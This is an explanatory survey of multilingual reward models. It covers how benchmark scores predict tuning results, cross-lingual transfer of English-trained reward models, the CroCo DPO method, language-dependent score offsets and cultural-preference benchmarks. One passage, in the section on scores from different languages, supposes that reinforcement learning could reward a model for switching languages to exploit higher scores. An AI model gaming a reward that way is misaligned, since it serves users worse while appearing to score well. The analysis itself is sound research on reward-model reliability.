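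### From benchmark score to tuned model

Even in English, a benchmark score predicts a reward model's performance much better in some uses than in others. The simplest use is best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes several answers and the reward model picks one. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick from 16 answers to prompts from seven standard tests. The reward models' scores on RewardBench 2 correlated closely (0.87) with the quality of their picks.

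The correlation mostly disappeared in reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained the same language model, Tülu 3 8B SFT, with 17 different reward models. Very weak reward models gave worse results, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2 produced about equally good language models. Some of the highest-scoring reward models barely helped; they had started from a different model than the one being trained, or had learned from different kinds of prompts. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a good reward model's training recipe to their own base model. This could complicate multilingual work, because the reward model with the best Hindi score may come from a different family than the language model a developer wants to tune.

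The original RewardBench, from which most of M-RewardBench is translated, did worse in another test. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) found that among top reward models, higher RewardBench scores went with worse results after tuning. LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* describes how the team used each reward model to tune a copy of Llama 3.1 8B with DPO, then collected 12,190 votes from people who compared the copies' answers without knowing which was which.

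### English or translated training data

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, tested whether a reward model for a language such as Spanish should be trained on data in that language. They collected 86,000 English preference pairs and used a translation model to produce Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese versions. They then trained a separate classifier on each version, starting from two multilingual models with 3 billion parameters, and tested the classifiers on their own translations of RewardBench.

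The English-trained classifiers scored higher on average than those trained in the language of the test, by 2.6 to 6.0 points across all four languages. The table gives this lead with and without the Reasoning section. A negative number means the English-trained classifier did worse.

| Test language | Llama 3B, all sections | Llama 3B, without Reasoning | Qwen 3B, all sections | Qwen 3B, without Reasoning | Qwen 7B, all sections |
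|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 4.3 | 3.5 | 2.6 | 1.8 | −0.9 |
| Italian | 6.0 | 4.9 | 3.2 | 3.1 | 0.9 |
| Korean | 4.3 | 1.4 | 4.3 | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| Chinese | 4.6 | −2.8 | 2.8 | −1.8 | 1.1 |

The English-trained classifiers' lead in Chinese comes entirely from Reasoning, where they were 17 and 27 points ahead. On Chinese chat they were 11 and 14 points behind, and the Llama classifier got only 54.7 per cent of the pairs right. A developer of a Chinese chatbot would probably care more about the chat result.

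The Reasoning scores also look suspect. ArmoRM, a classifier that Hong and colleagues included for comparison, scored 97.3 per cent on the English Reasoning pairs but 73.6 to 78.5 per cent on the translated ones. On M-RewardBench, the two best classifiers of 2024 lost only 5 to 7 points in that section. The most likely explanation is that Hong and colleagues' translation damaged some of the code or mathematics in the test.

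Translation may have damaged the training data too. Only the English classifiers learned from untranslated text, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of English from the harm done by translation. On the Chinese test, the Llama classifier trained on Chinese scored lowest of the five, below those trained on Spanish, Italian and Korean translations. That would be odd if the Chinese training data were as good as the rest. Hong and colleagues prefer a different explanation, that training in English disturbs a multilingual model's internal representations least. They measured how differently each model represented the same passage in five languages, and found that the English-trained classifiers stayed closest to the original model. But poor translations could also disturb those representations, so the two explanations are compatible. The English lead nearly vanished at 7 billion parameters,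 which suggests that the training language matters less when the base model is stronger.

An earlier study, *Reuse Your Rewards* (Wu, Balashankar and colleagues, 2024), avoids part of this problem because it trained reward models for summarisation on original human ratings in six languages. English was still most often the best source for tuning a model in another language, and a reward model from a different language sometimes worked better than one from the same language. Wu and colleagues also translated the ratings data into the target language before training the reward model. In best-of-N sampling, the answers these reward models picked beat the language model's ordinary answers 57.5 per cent of the time on average, against 58.8 without translation. So translation does some harm, but English ratings transfer well even when the alternative is original data. However, the English raters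 may have been better or more numerous. The study also found that a reward model's accuracy in the target language was a poor guide to which reward model would tune the best summariser there.

Hong and colleagues then tested their reward models in DPO training. They had Qwen2.5-7B write four answers to each of 10,000 translated prompts, paired the answers the reward model scored highest and lowest, and tuned the same model on these pairs. Tuning with labels from the English-trained reward model worked better than tuning with labels from the target-language one in Spanish, Italian and Korean, and equally well in Chinese. The largest gain over the untuned model was 9.3 points, in Spanish. GPT-4o judged the results, although on Hong and colleagues' own benchmark it had chosen the right answer in only 72 per cent of the Chinese pairs and 75 per cent of the Korean ones.

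### CroCo

By 2026 better English-trained reward models were available. Zhang, Basirat and Elliott used one of them, the classifier Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, in CroCo. Its preference data are in English, but its base model is multilingual.

They took 20,000 English prompts and translated them into Danish, Dutch, French, German, Italian and Spanish. For each prompt in each language, the model they wanted to tune wrote 64 answers, and the reward model scored them. The highest-scoring answer became the chosen one. For the rejected answer they didn't simply take the lowest score. If $\mu_x$ is the mean score of the answers to prompt $x$ and $\sigma_x$ their standard deviation, the rejected answer is

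$$y_r = \arg\min_{y}\left|R(x,y) - (\mu_x - 2\sigma_x)\right|$$

For example, with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1.5, the rule picks the answer whose score is closest to 2. Earlier work in English had found that training works better with this answer than with the lowest-scoring one. Zhang and colleagues then ran DPO on the pairs, either one language at a time or with all languages together.

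They tuned two models, EuroLLM-9B and the smaller aya-3B, and first gave them 32 structured tests of skills such as reading comprehension, knowledge and grammar. EuroLLM improved in 10 of 14 comparisons (seven languages, two training regimes), by about half a point on average. For aya, the paper's text reports gains in 11 of 14, but its results table shows gains in only 7. No change for aya exceeds 0.6 points, so DPO had little effect on its structured skills. Ordinary fine-tuning on the translated data in all languages did much worse, lowering the two models' scores by between 4 and 11 points.

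The gains were larger on open-ended prompts. Two language models judged each tuned model's answers against those of its untuned version, with a correction for length. A win rate of 50 per cent means no improvement.

| Language | EuroLLM, Qwen judge | EuroLLM, Magistral judge | aya, Qwen judge | aya, Magistral judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish | 53.8 | 51.1 | 61.0 | 49.3 |
| Dutch | 58.4 | 55.2 | 66.3 | 53.7 |
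| English | 54.9 | 56.9 | 55.5 | 47.4 |
| French | 58.3 | 54.4 | 60.1 | 53.5 |
| German | 56.8 | 54.7 | 62.0 | 53.3 |
| Italian | 54.5 | 53.9 | 60.7 | 50.4 |
| Spanish | 57.0 | 53.0 | 61.3 | 54.9 |
| Average | 56.2 | 54.2 | 61.0 | 51.8 |

EuroLLM's average lead fell by a third under the second judge, while aya's fell by more than four fifths. Magistral is the less accurate judge on M-RewardBench, and random mistakes would pull win rates towards 50 per cent, but they would shrink both models' leads in about the same proportion. The Qwen judge may also share some preferences with the reward model, which comes from the same family. In that case, part of aya's 61 per cent win rate would reflect training towards those shared preferences. Zhang and colleagues had no human judges who could settle this.

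CroCo makes a good case that an English-trained reward model can be useful in other European languages. EuroLLM also beat its untuned version in Galician, Irish, Maltese and Welsh when trained on each separately. But the experiment didn't include a reward model trained on preferences in those languages, so it can't show that English preferences are as good as local ones. All the languages use the Latin alphabet, and reward models had scored relatively well on most such languages in M-RewardBench, so Hindi, Hebrew or Persian would be a harder test.

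The source of the answers also mattered, as EuroLLM's gains mostly shrank or vanished when it trained on answers generated by aya. The benefit of translating the prompts was less clear. DPO on translated prompts beat DPO on English prompts in four of six languages, but the average advantage depends entirely on a large gain in Italian.

### When scores from different languages meet

CroCo relies on the reward model ranking answers correctly within one language, but scores can still be on different scales in different languages. Zhou and colleagues gave eight reward models and judges the same content in 23 languages and found that languages with less text on the web tended to get higher scores. Hindi, Hebrew and Arabic were near the top, and English, French and Italian were near the bottom. On a five-point scale, the judges' averages differed by up to half a point between languages. Machine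 translation could account for some of this, but bad translations would probably lower scores.

Suppose that a score is the sum of an answer's quality $q$ and a constant $b$ for its language $\ell$:

$$s(y,\ell) = q(y) + b_\ell$$

Two answers in the same language share the constant, so it cancels when a reward model compares them, as does any amount that depends only on the prompt. Pairwise accuracy therefore doesn't reveal the constant, and the constant doesn't affect best-of-N sampling or DPO pairs within a language. CroCo's rule for the rejected answer is also unaffected, because adding a constant to all 64 scores raises their mean by the same amount and leaves their standard deviation unchanged.

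When all languages share one threshold $T$, an answer passes if $q(y) \geq T - b_\ell$, so answers pass more easily in a language with a higher constant $b_\ell$. Zhou and colleagues set thresholds at the median score and found that the share of answers that passed differed between languages by up to 43 percentage points. One reward model ranked 93 per cent of English safety pairs and 87 per cent of Ukrainian ones correctly, yet about 23 per cent of the English answers passed, compared with about 67 per cent of the Ukrainian ones. In one pair, the worse answer accepted the premise that free speech leads to hate speech. The model ranked it below the better answer in both languages, but scored it −4.51 in English and +3.57 in Ukrainian, where it passed.

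The constant also matters when answers in different languages compete:

$$s(y_1,\text{Hindi}) - s(y_2,\text{English}) = q(y_1) - q(y_2) + b_{\text{Hindi}} - b_{\text{English}}$$

If Hindi's constant is 1 point higher than English's, a Hindi answer outscores an English one that is half a point better. Reinforcement learning could then reward a model for switching languages. With a penalty strength β of 0.5, the 1-point advantage multiplies the odds of a Hindi answer by $e^{2}$, or about 7.4. A model that answered a prompt in Hindi 1 per cent of the time would then do so about 7 per cent of the time.

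Zhou and colleagues suggest that models may learn to gain reward by switching languages, but they didn't train a model to test this. Their measurements also don't quite match that situation, because they translated the prompt and the answer together. A model that switches languages might answer an English prompt in Hindi, and a reward model might well give that answer a lower score.

Treating a score as the sum of quality and a constant for each language is also a simplification. Subtracting these constants reduced the gap in acceptance rates by 61 per cent on average. The rest remained because the spread of scores also differs between languages and some content gains more from translation than other content. Such corrections also require a program to identify the language, and these programs are unreliable for text that mixes languages.

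### Cultural preferences

All these experiments assume that a good answer in English is still good in Spanish or Korean. That is reasonable for arithmetic but less so for advice about a wedding or a funeral. Gureja and colleagues acknowledge that M-RewardBench doesn't explicitly test cultural preferences, although native speakers in their study sometimes disagreed with the English labels.

*Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for this called CARB. It has 8,576 prompts about knowledge, values, safety and idioms in ten cultures. Each prompt has one good answer and three bad ones, so random guessing would score 25 per cent. The researchers generated the good answers by giving strong language models notes about the right culture, and the bad ones by giving models notes about the wrong culture.

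Reward models ranked differently on CARB than on M-RewardBench. In Arabic, Chinese and Japanese, INF-ORM, a 70-billion-parameter classifier, scored 90.4 on M-RewardBench, 10 points above GPT-4o, but 70.7 on CARB, slightly below GPT-4o. CARB's hardest questions were about values. They come from the World Values Survey, which records how opinion is divided within each country, so it is debatable whether a whole culture has a single correct answer.

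CARB's team also ran the kind of experiment that Gureja and colleagues had left for later. They trained Tülu 3 8B SFT by reinforcement learning with 17 reward models and tested the results on three multilingual sets of cultural questions. M-RewardBench scores explained less than 10 per cent of the differences between the tuned models, while CARB scores explained more than 60 per cent. A cultural benchmark would be expected to predict cultural results better, and the comparison provides little evidence about mathematics, coding or general chat. With only 17 reward models, the experiment could also have missed a moderate link with M-RewardBench. But a developer who wants a model to handle local customs well shouldn't choose its reward model by M-RewardBench alone.

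Some reward models also seemed to judge culture by superficial cues. The team changed the central cultural fact in an answer and, separately, made superficial changes: removing the culture's name, rephrasing the answer or translating it. The weaker reward models' scores changed more after the superficial changes than after the factual one. In another test, the team kept the prompt in one language and translated only the answer, a comparison missing from Zhou and colleagues' study. Some classifier reward models favoured English answers, so training with them would push a model towards English rather than Hindi.

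### What a developer can do

An English-trained reward model on a strong multilingual base model is a sensible starting point and is cheaper than collecting preferences in every language. The developer should still test it in each language and on each kind of task, preferably with answers written in that language. An average would have hidden the near-random Chinese chat score in Hong and colleagues' experiment.

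Preference pairs are safer to build from answers to the same prompt in the same language. If the system needs absolute scores, for instance to filter out harmful answers, the developer should check how many good and bad answers would pass in each language before setting a common threshold.

Native speakers should then compare the tuned model with the untuned one without knowing which is which. An automatic judge can't replace this step, because CroCo's two judges disagreed too much about aya. The test needs a fair number of comparisons, because even with 400 the standard error is about 2.5 points, and a 55 per cent win rate would be barely distinguishable from chance.
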